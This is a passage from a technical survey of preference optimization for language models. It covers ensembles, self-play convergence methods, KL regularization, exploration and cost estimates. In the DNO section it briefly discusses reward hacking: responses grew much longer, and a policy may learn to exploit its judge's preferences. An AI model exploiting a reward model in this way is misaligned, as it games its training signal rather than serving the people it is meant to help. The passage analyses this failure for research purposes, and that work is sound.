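Researchers first used ensembles in preference learning to make reward models more reliable. Barla and colleagues cite two studies, by Coste and colleagues (2023) and Fisch and colleagues (2024), in which ensembles reduced overoptimization. Houliston and colleagues describe a method by Zhai and colleagues (2023) that deliberately trains diverse reward models and subtracts their disagreement from the mean reward. The main weakness of this approach is that disagreement reveals only the errors that differ between models, so the models need to be diverse.

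Suppose four models give D a 92%, 90%, 88% and 90% chance of beating A, when the true chance is 20%. The mean is 0.90 and the standard deviation is 0.014, so k = 1 lowers the score only to 0.886. To bring the score below 1/2, k would have to be more than 28. With that k, the earlier comparison between A and B, where the standard deviation was 0.187, would score far below zero. Adding more models wouldn't help, because they all share the error.

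The models are likely to share errors because they usually start from the same pretrained network and learn from the same labels. If labellers tend to favour long answers, every random sample of the comparisons contains that tendency, and the models will all score longer answers higher. If D never appears in the dataset, no sample contains it. The models then score D by its resemblance to other responses, and networks with the same pretraining may represent that resemblance in the same way.

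Resampling works better against errors that come from a few misleading labels. Suppose a bad response appears in only one comparison and wins by chance, as in Rashidinejad and Tian's counterexample to χPO. How many models train on that comparison depends on how the developer divides the data. With five models each trained on a random 90% of the data, as in the GPT-2 experiment, all five train on it 59% of the time. With four models trained on standard bootstrap samples, which draw comparisons with replacement, all four train on it about 16% of the time. With disjoint subsets, as in PEPO, only one model trains on it, and the others can outvote that model. But each model then learns from less data, which is why PEPO's results got worse with too many models.

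Policy training makes the models' remaining shared errors matter more. An ensemble may be well calibrated on ordinary responses, but a policy that maximizes the penalized score moves towards responses that all the models overrate, because there is no penalty where the models agree. The adversary in P3O can adjust to this shift because it keeps updating during training, unlike a fixed ensemble.

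## What do these methods cost, and do they converge?

Protecting against a bad preference model requires extra memory, computation or both. The table below lists what each method needs, where K is the number of responses sampled per prompt and L is the number of models in an ensemble. The counts follow from the published algorithms and are not measurements. SPPO, which has no pessimism, serves as a baseline.

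| Method | Models trained | Other models needed | Responses sampled per prompt | Preference-model calls per prompt | Main settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | policy | previous policy, preference model | K per round | K(K − 1)/2 | η, K |
| SPAC | policy | previous policy | 1 per round | none | λ, η |
| P3O | policy, preference model | moving average, reference policy, fitted preference model | 2 per step | 1, plus 2 for each pair in the λ penalty | β, λ, α, γ, two learning rates |
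| Iterative χPO | policy | reference policy, previous policy, fitted preference model | 1 per round, plus 2 at the start | 2 | β, s, clipping range |
| SPPO with a pairwise ensemble | policy, after L preference models | previous policy, L preference models | K per round | L·K(K − 1)/2 | η, K, L, k |
| PEPO | L small adapters | shared base model | none during training | none | β, L |

### Memory

Training a model with the widely used Adam optimizer takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, while a model that only makes predictions takes roughly 2. At these rates, if every model has 8 billion parameters, SPAC needs about 144 GB and P3O about 304 GB, not counting the memory for processing text.

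SPAC can save a little more memory. Its responses don't change within a round, so a developer can compute the previous policy's probabilities once, store them and unload that policy. Similarly, each preference model in an ensemble can score the round's responses in turn and be unloaded before training starts. P3O samples new responses at every step and updates the preference model on them, so all five of its networks have to stay available.

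### Scoring every pair

Suppose a developer samples 8 responses to each of 20,000 prompts in one round. Each prompt gives 8 × 7/2 = 28 pairs, so the round has 560,000 pairs. Scoring each pair with five preference models takes 2.8 million calls. A neural preference model may also assign a higher probability to whichever response comes first in its input, which breaks the rule p(y, y') = 1 − p(y', y). Scoring both orders and averaging restores the rule but doubles the number of calls to 5.6 million.

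A language model performs about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token it reads. If each call reads a prompt and two responses totaling 800 tokens, 2.8 million calls to 8-billion-parameter models take about 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations. A GPU that sustains 100 trillion operations per second would need about 100 hours, or about 5 hours with 0.4-billion-parameter models like PairRM.

Two alternatives would take less compute. Scoring the same 160,000 responses with five reward models would take 800,000 calls on shorter inputs, but it would require the Bradley–Terry assumption. Comparing each response with only two of the others would also take 800,000 calls, though the estimated win rates would be noisier.

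*COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2026) reports a measured training time of around 100 hours on eight A6000 GPUs for each of the iterative methods it compared. That is about 44 GPU-hours for each of the 18 iterations, which used 10,000 prompts and five responses per prompt. None of these methods is pessimistic, and two reward models did the scoring, so the figure is only a starting point for estimating how much compute P3O or an ensemble would need.

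The guarantees can require far more computation than the experiments used. In the earlier example, the theorem's settings for iterative χPO required 12,000 rounds on 60,000 prompts, which would mean 720 million sampled responses and 1.44 billion preference-model calls.

### Why the last policy can cycle

The number of rounds matters because most self-play guarantees apply to an average over rounds. The self-play update is a form of mirror descent, and in a cyclic game its latest policy can keep getting worse while the average improves.

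The table illustrates this with the 0.7 cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It follows the exact update with η = 0.1, starting from a policy that answers A half the time. The last two columns give the win rate against the strongest rival, first for the current policy and then for the average of all policies so far.

| Round | A | B | C | Current policy | Average policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
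| 0 | 50% | 25% | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 3 | 7% | 20% | 73% | 37% | 46% |
| 6 | 7% | 92% | 2% | 32% | 47% |
| 9 | 96% | 4% | 0% | 31% | 47% |

After nine rounds the policy is back to favouring A, but more extremely than at the start. A short calculation shows that it can never settle down. Let u be the uniform policy, which is the Nash policy here, and let Z_t again be the normalizing constant. The update changes the distance from u by

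KL(u‖π_{t+1}) − KL(u‖π_t) = log Z_t − p(u, π_t)/η.

The uniform policy wins half the time against every policy, so the last term is 1/(2η). Z_t is the average of exp(p(y, π_t)/η) over responses y drawn from π_t. Since π_t also wins half the time against itself, log Z_t is at least 1/(2η), by the convexity of the exponential. The distance therefore grows in every round unless all three responses have the same win rate against π_t. The distance still grows with smaller steps, but more slowly.

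The average policy does better because different rounds favor different responses. In *Improving LLM General Preference Alignment via Optimistic Online Mirror Descent*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) prove that after T rounds with a suitable step size, the average policy has a duality gap of at most 4√(D/T), where D is the largest KL divergence of any policy from the initial one. A gap of 0.1 means that the best opposing policy wins 55% of comparisons against the average policy. If the least likely response has an initial probability of e^(−100), D is 100 and the bound guarantees that gap only after 160,000 rounds.

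### Why nobody deploys the average

Only one policy in the mixture generates each response, so generation takes no more computation than usual. However, every policy must be stored and ready to load. A 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB at 2 bytes per parameter. The starting model and the policies from three rounds would take 56 GB, which is manageable, but the 12,000 policies in the χPO example would take 168 TB. Small adapters on a shared base model would reduce storage, but the developer would still be serving early, poorly trained policies.

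Averaging the networks' weights gives a single model, and P3O's opponent is a moving average of this kind. But a network's output isn't linear in its weights, so the averaged network generally behaves differently from the mixture, and the theorem doesn't apply to it.

In practice, researchers keep the last policy or the best checkpoint. Choosing the best checkpoint requires a judge. If they use the learned preference model, its errors affect the choice. Using a person or a stronger model instead requires information beyond the fixed dataset.

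### Moving the reference policy

A KL penalty like INPO's can stop the spiral, but the policy then settles at the equilibrium of the regularized game instead of the original Nash policy. Two methods remove this bias by solving a sequence of regularized games. They solve the first game with the starting model as the reference policy, make the solution the new reference policy, and repeat. With a penalty weight of τ, each exact solution satisfies

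π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(p(y, π_{t+1})/τ).

The only difference from ordinary self-play is that the win rate is measured against the new policy instead of the old one. On the 0.7 cycle, this change alone turns the outward spiral into an inward one. Starting from the same policy as before, with τ = 0.1, four updates of the reference policy lead to about 31% A, 35% B and 34% C. The strongest rival then wins less than 51% of comparisons. But each update requires solving a whole game, whereas ordinary self-play takes a single step.

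Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (MPO), call the moving reference policy a magnet. Within each regularized game, MPO approaches the equilibrium at a linear rate, meaning that each exact step multiplies the bound on the remaining distance by a fixed factor below 1. They prove that the successive magnets converge to the Nash policy of the original game.

The practical version of MPO updates the magnet after a set number of steps because it is hard to tell when a language model has reached an equilibrium. The magnet also serves as the opponent, so MPO stores only the policy being trained, the magnet and the preference model. It samples three responses per prompt: one from the policy, one from the opponent and one as a baseline that reduces noise in the gradient.

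Wang and colleagues trained Gemma-2B for safety over three rounds. On prompts from one safety dataset, its harmfulness score from a separate model fell from 6.37 to −11.38, where lower is safer. With the same number of training prompts but no self-play, the score fell only to −4.18. GPT-4o preferred the final model's answers to the starting model's in 79.5% of comparisons and preferred the starting model's in 9.6%. General ability changed much less. Four rounds raised Llama-3-8B's average on the second version of the Open LLM Leaderboard from 33.16 to 33.95.

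### COMAL

COMAL (Convergent Meta Alignment Algorithm) uses the same moving reference policy and can solve each regularized game with an existing method such as INPO. Liu and colleagues prove that its last policy converges to a Nash policy of the original game, even if each regularized game is solved approximately. They present this tolerance as an advance on MPO, although the published MPO paper also mentions an extension to approximate solutions.

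The permitted error shrinks like 1/t⁴, where t indexes the regularized games, and its constant depends on the smallest probability in the Nash policy. In the 0.7 cycle with the starting policy above, the permitted error in the first game is about 10⁻¹⁸. With τ = 0.1, the paper's convergence rate guarantees this accuracy after about 3,800 exact steps, while the experiments ran six INPO iterations per game.

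The theorem also assumes that some Nash policy gives positive probability to every response that the starting model can produce. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, including gibberish that loses to every sensible answer, and no Nash policy would use such a response. The assumption is therefore less mild than Liu and colleagues say. The proof relies on it to keep probabilities away from zero. The algorithm may still converge without it, but the theorem doesn't establish that.

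In a small game with a cycle, COMAL was the only method tested that reached the Nash policy. Iterative DPO, iterative IPO and SPPO spiralled away from it, and INPO converged to a biased equilibrium. COMAL's final policy won at least 60.2% of comparisons with each rival method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and at least 56.9% on Qwen2.5-7B.

These win rates come from the same pair of reward models that provided the training signal, so they measure how well COMAL optimizes a known target. COMAL's advantage is smaller and less consistent when GPT-4 is the judge.

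| Model and benchmark | COMAL | INPO | Iterative IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, AlpacaEval | 53.5 | 51.6 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Arena-Hard | 41.3 | 41.0 | 43.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, AlpacaEval | 42.2 | 39.8 | 42.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Arena-Hard | 63.0 | 62.2 | 64.5 |

COMAL beats INPO in all four rows but loses to iterative IPO in three. In the Llama comparison, the first six iterations of COMAL were INPO with a weak KL penalty of 0.002. COMAL then raised the penalty to 0.1, while INPO and iterative IPO each kept one penalty throughout and, at 0.002, deteriorated after six iterations. Running INPO with the same change of penalty but a fixed reference policy would show how much the moving reference contributes.

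### Optimistic mirror descent

Optimistic mirror descent attacks the spiral by anticipating the opponent's next move. It assumes that the win rates will keep changing as they did in the last round. In place of the current win rate, the update uses

2·p(y, π_t) − p(y, π_{t−1}).

On the 0.7 cycle with η = 0.4, once the policy is close to equilibrium, its distance from equilibrium grows by about 4% per round with the ordinary update and shrinks by about 5% with the optimistic one. The optimistic update works only if the steps are small enough. At η = 0.1 the steps are larger, and it spirals outward too.

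Zhang and colleagues build this into ONPO (Optimistic Nash Policy Optimization). It trains two policies per round, an auxiliary one and the one that generates responses, so it takes roughly twice the training work of INPO. They prove that the duality gap shrinks like 1/T instead of 1/√T, because a term that measures how far the policy moves cancels the errors in the predicted win rates.

The stated bound, 4√D/T, can't be right when D is large. Suppose the least likely response starts with probability e^(−100) and always beats the others, which tie among themselves. With the theorem's step size, its log-odds rise by only about 0.25 per round. After 300 rounds, the average policy still gives it almost no probability, so the duality gap is nearly 1, while the stated bound is 0.13. The usual argument gives 4D/T instead. That would still be a large improvement, reaching a gap of 0.1 in 4,000 rounds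 instead of 160,000.

ONPO's theorem covers the average policy, but its implementation returns the last one. Liu and colleagues list this kind of optimistic update among the methods whose last policy converges, but such results assume exact updates on a finite list of responses. ONPO improved on the strongest competing method's AlpacaEval 2.0 score by a relative 21.2% with Mistral-Instruct and 9.9% with Llama-3-8B.

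### A faster route to the wrong equilibrium

MPO, COMAL and ONPO all treat the preference function as given. If it is a fitted model with errors, better convergence brings the policy more reliably to the equilibrium of the wrong game. In the example with the overrated response D, the equilibrium policy always answers D. With a penalty weight of 0.1, INPO stopped at 36% D, but COMAL reaches 97% in its second game because its reference policy has also shifted toward D.

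A moving reference policy therefore removes one of the few protections ordinary offline methods have. The natural fix is to combine the moving reference with an adversarial preference model, but the convergence proofs don't apply to the combination.

### Do the proofs survive an adversary?

COMAL's proof rests on an inequality that holds for any Nash policy π*:

KL(π*‖π_{t+1}) ≤ KL(π*‖π_t) − KL(π_{t+1}‖π_t) − [p(π*, π_{t+1}) − 1/2]/τ.

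Since π* wins at least half the time against every policy, the bracket is never negative, and the policy never moves away from π*. This step fails if an adversary picks a new preference function in each round, because a Nash policy for one function may lose under the next, making the bracket negative. Using the pessimistic game's own solution as π* doesn't help, because its guaranteed win rate can be well below one half. MPO's proof also requires a single fixed game. Gupta and colleagues note that pessimism breaks the symmetry between players, and the single-policy versions of all three methods depend on that symmetry.

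Guarantees for the average policy are more robust because the standard bound for mirror descent holds for any sequence of bounded rewards, including rewards that an adversary chooses after seeing the current policy. Ji and colleagues use this bound to handle the critic in SPAC's theorem, which is why the theorem is about the mixture of policies from all rounds.

More of the convergence theory applies to the pessimistic game when the opponent is fixed, for instance at the reference policy, and the adversary controls only the preference function. For a finite list of responses, the payoff is then linear in each of the policy's probabilities and the table of preferences. If the uncertainty set is convex, this is an ordinary two-player game, and general last-iterate methods apply, though they have to update both players. If the adversary also chooses the opponent, the game loses this structure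 because the payoff multiplies two of the adversary's own choices.

SPAC's last policy can also converge without averaging if η is large enough to keep the steps small. In the earlier example where A beats B in 70% of stored comparisons, the equilibrium for λ = 1 is to answer A 70% of the time. Near this equilibrium, each round multiplies the policy's deviation from it by 1 − 0.84/η. With η = 1, the deviation shrinks by 84% per round. With η below 0.42, the policy swings from one side of the equilibrium to the other, overshooting by more each time.

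SPAC's training loss was near zero in the third round, which suggests that the policy was still changing, although Ji and colleagues take it as a sign that SPAC was close to convergence. If the policy had stopped changing, all its log-ratios to the previous policy would be zero, and with λ = 1 the loss would be 2 log 2, or about 1.39. A loss near zero requires large log-ratios, so the policy was still changing substantially on the training responses. The benchmark average did level off, rising by only 0.12 points in that round, but scores can stay stable while the policy keeps changing.

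P3O has neither kind of guarantee. SPAC's averaging theorem assumes the critic is solved exactly, but P3O updates its preference model only one gradient step at a time.

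## Is explicit pessimism needed at all?

Several papers from 2026 leave out the adversarial preference model to avoid its drawbacks. Some use only the KL penalty, while others collect new labels or correct the preference model's predictions in some other way.

### KL regularization on its own

Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, analyse a very simple method. It fits a preference function to the stored comparisons by least squares, then solves the KL-regularized preference game as if the fit were correct. They prove that the duality gap of the result is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most a constant times

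(1/β + 1/β³)·C_uni·log(|F|/δ)/n,

where n is the number of comparisons, |F| is the number of candidate preference functions and β is the weight of the KL penalty. Earlier guarantees for this game used pessimism and shrank only like 1/√n.

The bound shrinks faster because errors in the fit have only a second-order effect on the regularized game. Suppose A and B tie, the reference policy gives each half the time, and A's fitted win rate against B is 51%. With β = 0.1, the policy that solves the fitted game gives A about 52.5% of the time. The best challenger gains about 0.000125 in penalized payoff, far less than the error of 0.01 in the win rate. Doubling the error to 0.02 roughly quadruples the gain. Since the fit's typical error shrinks like 1/√n, the challenger's gain shrinks like 1/n.

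Zhang and colleagues also need to control how far the fitted equilibrium lies from the true one. They use the rule p(y, y') = 1 − p(y', y), which cancels some of the errors and leaves only those in comparisons between the true equilibrium policy and some other response. The data therefore have to cover every such comparison, but they don't have to cover the policy that the algorithm learns. This requirement is unilateral coverage again, and C_uni measures how badly the data fail to meet it.

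Leaving out the adversary also lets one policy play itself, because the two players' win rates still add up to 1. Zhang and colleagues give a self-play version whose last policy has the same guarantee plus an optimization error. With the constants in their proof, this error is 24/(β√(T + 1)) after T rounds. At β = 0.1, reducing it to 0.1 takes about 5.8 million rounds.

### The price of a small β

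The factor 1/β + 1/β³ is 2 at β = 1, about 1,000 at β = 0.1 and about a million at β = 0.01. The new bound is therefore smaller than the pessimistic one only with enough data. Suppose the pessimistic bound has its usual form, √(C_uni·log(|F|/δ)/n), with C_uni = 1, δ = 0.05 and 1,100 candidate functions. Ignoring constants, the new bound is smaller once the number of comparisons, n, exceeds about 40 at β = 1 or about 10 million at β = 0.1.

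A large β isn't a way out if the goal is to win comparisons, because the theorem concerns the regularized equilibrium. In the regularized game, a rival pays β times its KL divergence from the reference policy. Even a policy with a duality gap of zero may therefore lose to that rival with probability up to

1/2 + β·KL(π'‖π_ref).

If a rival always gives the same response, and the reference policy assigns that response probability e^(−100), then limiting the rival's win rate to 55% by this formula requires β = 0.0005. That makes 1/β³ equal to 8 billion.

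The result doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem of Huang and colleagues, because that theorem concerns the unregularized game and assumes only that the data cover a Nash policy. In their example, the data contain E and F but not G or H. If the reference policy never produces G or H either, the regularized game excludes them, so their absence from the data isn't a problem. If it does produce them, C_uni is infinite and the new theorem gives no guarantee.

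The example with the overrated response D, which appears in no label, works the same way. With β = 0.1, D's share is 36% in the fitted game's equilibrium but only 0.05% in the true game's. The theorem doesn't rule out this failure because the missing labels make C_uni infinite. Its coverage assumption takes the place of pessimism, so the theorem doesn't show that a KL penalty can make up for missing data.

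### Coverage around the reference policy

Nobody can check unilateral coverage in advance, because it depends on an equilibrium the algorithm hasn't found yet. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) replaces the unknown equilibrium with the reference policy. Its condition requires data on every case in which one player deviates while the others follow their reference policies. The game can have any number of players, and their rewards don't have to add up to a constant.

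The resulting bound for a Nash equilibrium again shrinks like 1/n, but it includes a factor of e^(m/β), which limits how far the equilibrium can move from the reference policies. For two players, this factor is about 7 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1. The coverage condition also remains very demanding. If the data policy gives some response a probability of one in a million, C_uni is at least a million.

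Chen and Zhang find that the fast rate depends on the players acting independently. They also analyse an easier target, the coarse correlated equilibrium, in which players may coordinate through a shared signal. In that setting the errors no longer cancel, and the guarantee weakens to 1/√n, the same rate as for pessimistic methods. Their paper and *Beyond Pessimism* are both theoretical, so neither shows how KL regularization alone compares with pessimism on a language model.

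### New labels

If the labels don't cover the policy's current outputs, a developer with a budget can collect more. The practical version of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) does this in every round. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented this version in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* and compared it with an offline method. They ran the experiments in 2024 on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1.

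The training used about 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts, divided among three rounds. For each prompt, the current policy wrote five responses and GPT-4o wrote a sixth. GPT-4o then rated all six from 0 to 6, and the policy was trained with the DPO loss on pairs whose ratings differed widely, usually by at least two points. Some pairs from earlier rounds stayed in the training data. The offline method was DPO on UltraFeedback's stored responses and ratings.

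The table shows length-controlled AlpacaEval 2.0 win rates against GPT-4o and an older GPT-4 model, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| Training | Llama against GPT-4o | Llama against GPT-4 | Mistral against GPT-4o | Mistral against GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 49.6% | 6.8% | 18.4% |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 66.4% | 7.1% | 23.3% |
| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 61.4% | 9.9% | 33.6% |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 64.9% | 13.6% | 38.7% |
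| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 70.2% | 18.4% | 38.2% |

DNO beat offline DPO in all four comparisons, though on Llama it took three rounds for its win rate against the older opponent to pass offline DPO's. But DNO also learned from GPT-4o's own answers. In a separate set of runs on Llama, removing these answers lowered the win rate against GPT-4o from 43.9% to 37.0%, the same as offline DPO's. New ratings of the policy's own responses may therefore account for little of the advantage. Tsai and colleagues caution that the two runs used different data and amounts of training. They propose testing whether repeated sampling adds anything by training offline DPO on the pairs from DNO's first round with a matched budget, but they didn't run this test.

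All results come from single runs, and GPT-4o served as teacher, judge and one of the opponents. Responses also grew much longer, from an average of 1,375 characters to 7,506 for Mistral. Tsai and colleagues note that reward hacking would produce this pattern, although length alone doesn't prove it. New labels correct a preference model's errors only if the labeller doesn't share them, and a policy can also learn to exploit GPT-4o's preferences.

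The process took about 126,000 calls to GPT-4o and 35 to 45 hours, with four A100 GPUs for generation and training. Larger open models from the same families as the trained models could replace GPT-4o as the rater. With these raters, Llama kept 62% of the gain it made with GPT-4o, and Mistral kept 82%. The study doesn't include a pessimistic method, so it can't show how much pessimism would have helped with the original labels.

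### Exploring uncertain responses

New labels help only if the policy produces the responses that need labelling. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, prove that ordinary self-play can fail at this. They construct a game for INPO, the direct self-play method with a KL penalty, in which the reference policy almost never gives an informative response. With n labelled pairs per round, INPO's duality gap stays above a fixed constant through round T, with probability at least 1 − δ, as long as

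4n(T + 1) ≤ δ·e^(1/(4β)).

With δ = 1/2 and β = 0.1, the result is not very informative, because it only shows that INPO may not have found a good policy after labelling about one pair. With the same δ and β = 0.01, INPO may still not have found one after labelling about 9 billion pairs.

The ENPO algorithm adds a second policy called the explorer. The explorer samples responses on which the current policy could still disagree strongly with an alternative policy, given the pairs collected so far. Like Sim-OPRL in control problems, ENPO thus collects the comparisons that a pessimistic algorithm would avoid. The theorem removes the exponential dependence on 1/β, but its schedule requires about 26 million labeled comparisons over 100 rounds.

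ENPO combines optimism with a term that Nan and colleagues call pessimistic, which raises the probability of the policy's own recent responses. This term keeps each policy close to the previous one and makes the updates more stable. It doesn't assume unfavourable preferences, so it isn't pessimism in the uncertainty-set sense.

Optimistic and pessimistic algorithms can differ only in the sign of a term in the loss. XPO, an optimistic version of DPO by Xie and colleagues, adds a term that lowers the probability of responses from the reference policy, which pushes the trained policy to try others. The imitation term in Rashidinejad and Tian's POWER raises the probability of preferred responses in the dataset. XPO can encourage unfamiliar responses because it will get labels for them.

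Nan and colleagues tested a simplified algorithm, DENPO, on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with three rounds of 20,000 prompts. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over three training runs. AlpacaEval scores are length-controlled win rates with GPT-4 Turbo as judge.

| Step size, relative to default | INPO, AlpacaEval | DENPO, AlpacaEval | INPO, Arena-Hard | DENPO, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
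| 1 | 45.8 ± 0.5% | 44.3 ± 0.8% | 50.8 ± 1.9% | 50.7 ± 2.1% |
| 2 | 44.2 ± 1.8% | 45.5 ± 0.9% | 48.6 ± 2.0% | 53.1 ± 2.2% |
| 4 | 39.6 ± 1.8% | 47.5 ± 2.1% | 38.7 ± 2.4% | 51.4 ± 3.0% |
| 8 | 26.8 ± 1.6% | 47.9 ± 1.5% | 17.7 ± 5.4% | 55.1 ± 2.2% |

At the default step size, DENPO's extra terms bring no benefit. Larger steps hurt INPO but not DENPO, so DENPO's best setting beats INPO's best by 2.1 points on AlpacaEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard. The comparison doesn't show whether the explorer or the stabilizing term is responsible. The KL penalty also became weaker in the last two rows.

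In these experiments a fixed reward model supplied the labels, so exploration could yield more labels from that model but no new information about people. Exploration could even do harm. If the explorer tries D and the reward model wrongly gives D a 90% win rate, the policy learns to produce D sooner.

### Calibrating overconfident wins

A developer who can't get new labels might instead correct the fitted model's predictions. *S-SPPO* addresses one particular fault, which is that a preference model may predict a near-certain win between two responses that say almost the same thing. It replaces the predicted win probability p̂ with

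1/2 + (1 − S)·(p̂ − 1/2),

where S is a similarity score from 0 to 1, computed by a separate text-embedding model. A predicted win rate of 95% falls to 54.5% when S = 0.9, but only to 86% when S = 0.2. A second term in the loss keeps the policy's internal representations of the two responses apart.

Similarity is the same in both directions, so the corrected win probabilities still add up to 1. Single-policy self-play therefore keeps its justification.

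On Llama-3-8B, S-SPPO scored 47.5% on length-controlled AlpacaEval with GPT-4 Turbo as judge, compared with 44.8% for SPPO. The corrected probabilities alone gave 46.2%, and the second term alone gave 45.2%. Over three rounds, SPPO's score on Arena-Hard fell from 31.0 to 29.8, while S-SPPO's rose from 30.0 to 31.5. These differences are small, but SPPO's decline on an outside benchmark is consistent with overoptimization.

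The correction offers little protection against D because similarity doesn't measure coverage. If D is unlike the familiar responses, with S = 0.1, its predicted win rate falls only from 90% to 86%.

### Solving the game at inference time

In *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) align a language model without training it, by solving a small preference game for each prompt. Their Best-of-Nash algorithm draws N responses from the base model, predicts the winner of every pair, computes an equilibrium over the N responses and samples the answer from that equilibrium. A second algorithm replaces the exact equilibrium computation with self-play updates. They report that both algorithms improve substantially on the base model on three datasets and match a fine-tuned model's win rate on TL;DR summarization.

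The duality gap of Best-of-Nash is at most 3εC if the number of samples per prompt, N, is at least 4C·log(2/ε). Here ε is the preference model's root-mean-square error on pairs from the base model, and C is the largest coverage coefficient of any policy, which equals 1 divided by the probability of the base model's least likely response. With ε = 0.01, the bound is informative only if every possible response has a probability above 3%. Even then, the method needs about 700 samples per prompt, or roughly 250,000 comparisons.

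Hosseini and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound, up to a constant. So in the worst case, no algorithm with the same base model and preference model can do much better, and a better method for solving the game can't make up for poor coverage.

A small N offers some protection, because sampling N responses can't make any response more than N times as likely. If the base model produces D 1% of the time, D appears among eight samples about 8% of the time. Best-of-Nash always chooses D when it appears, since the preference model predicts that D beats everything else, so it outputs D about 8% of the time. That is still much better than the 97% that D reached after two rounds of self-play. With the 700 samples that the theorem requires, D would almost always appear, and this protection would be lost.

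### The case for keeping pessimism

The earlier objection that KL penalties also block well-supported improvements applies here too. In the example with D, keeping D's share below 5% requires a β of about 0.24. At that β, a response with the same predicted advantage and 1% starting share would also stay below 5%, even if thousands of labels supported the prediction. An adversary constrained by the labels can distinguish the two cases.

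*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* takes this argument further and treats the KL penalty as the unnecessary part. According to the paper's analysis, best-of-n sampling under the pessimistic reward model from its method, PET, does about as well as best-of-n sampling under any other reward model, whenever the data cover the latter. Adding a KL penalty to the same game gives a weaker guarantee in that analysis.

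PPO's success without a penalty in the summarization experiments fits this analysis. In a second test on IMDB film reviews, where the true reward was available, the policy trained on PET's reward model scored significantly higher than the baselines, according to the paper. This is evidence that pessimism can replace a KL penalty, though it holds only for Bradley–Terry rewards. *Beyond Pessimism* proposes the opposite.

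For pairwise preferences, the closest evidence is that P3O didn't deteriorate at β = 10⁻⁵. At that value, the factor 1/β³ in the KL-only bound is 10¹⁵, which is too large for that theory to explain the result. P3O's moving-average opponent, its choice of settings or its adversary might explain it.

### A comparison that would isolate pessimism

The simplest test is to run P3O twice, once with the adversary updating and once with the preference model frozen. Everything else would stay the same, including the labels, starting policy, moving-average opponent and number of steps. Each version would need its own search over β with the same number of trials, because a frozen model may do well with a stronger penalty. The search should also include other regularizers, since RSPO improved on SPPO without any pessimism.

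Researchers should choose settings using only held-out labels from the original dataset, not the final judge. Running each version with several seeds would show whether the difference between versions exceeds the variation between runs.

Researchers could measure overoptimization directly by using a large pairwise model in place of the human labellers. They would train the smaller preference model on its labels, then track the learned and true win rates throughout training. Removing one kind of response from the dataset would change only the coverage. If the adversary helps only when those responses are missing, the benefit comes from pessimism about coverage. If it helps equally with complete data, it probably works as a general regularizer. A third version could use a fixed budget for new labels, to show how many would give the same benefit as the adversary.

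None of these papers reports such a comparison for pairwise preferences. Gupta and colleagues' comparison of P3O with Nash-EMA comes close, but they used different KL penalties for the two methods. The PET experiments varied pessimism and the KL penalty separately, but they used scalar rewards and ordinary policy training instead of self-play.
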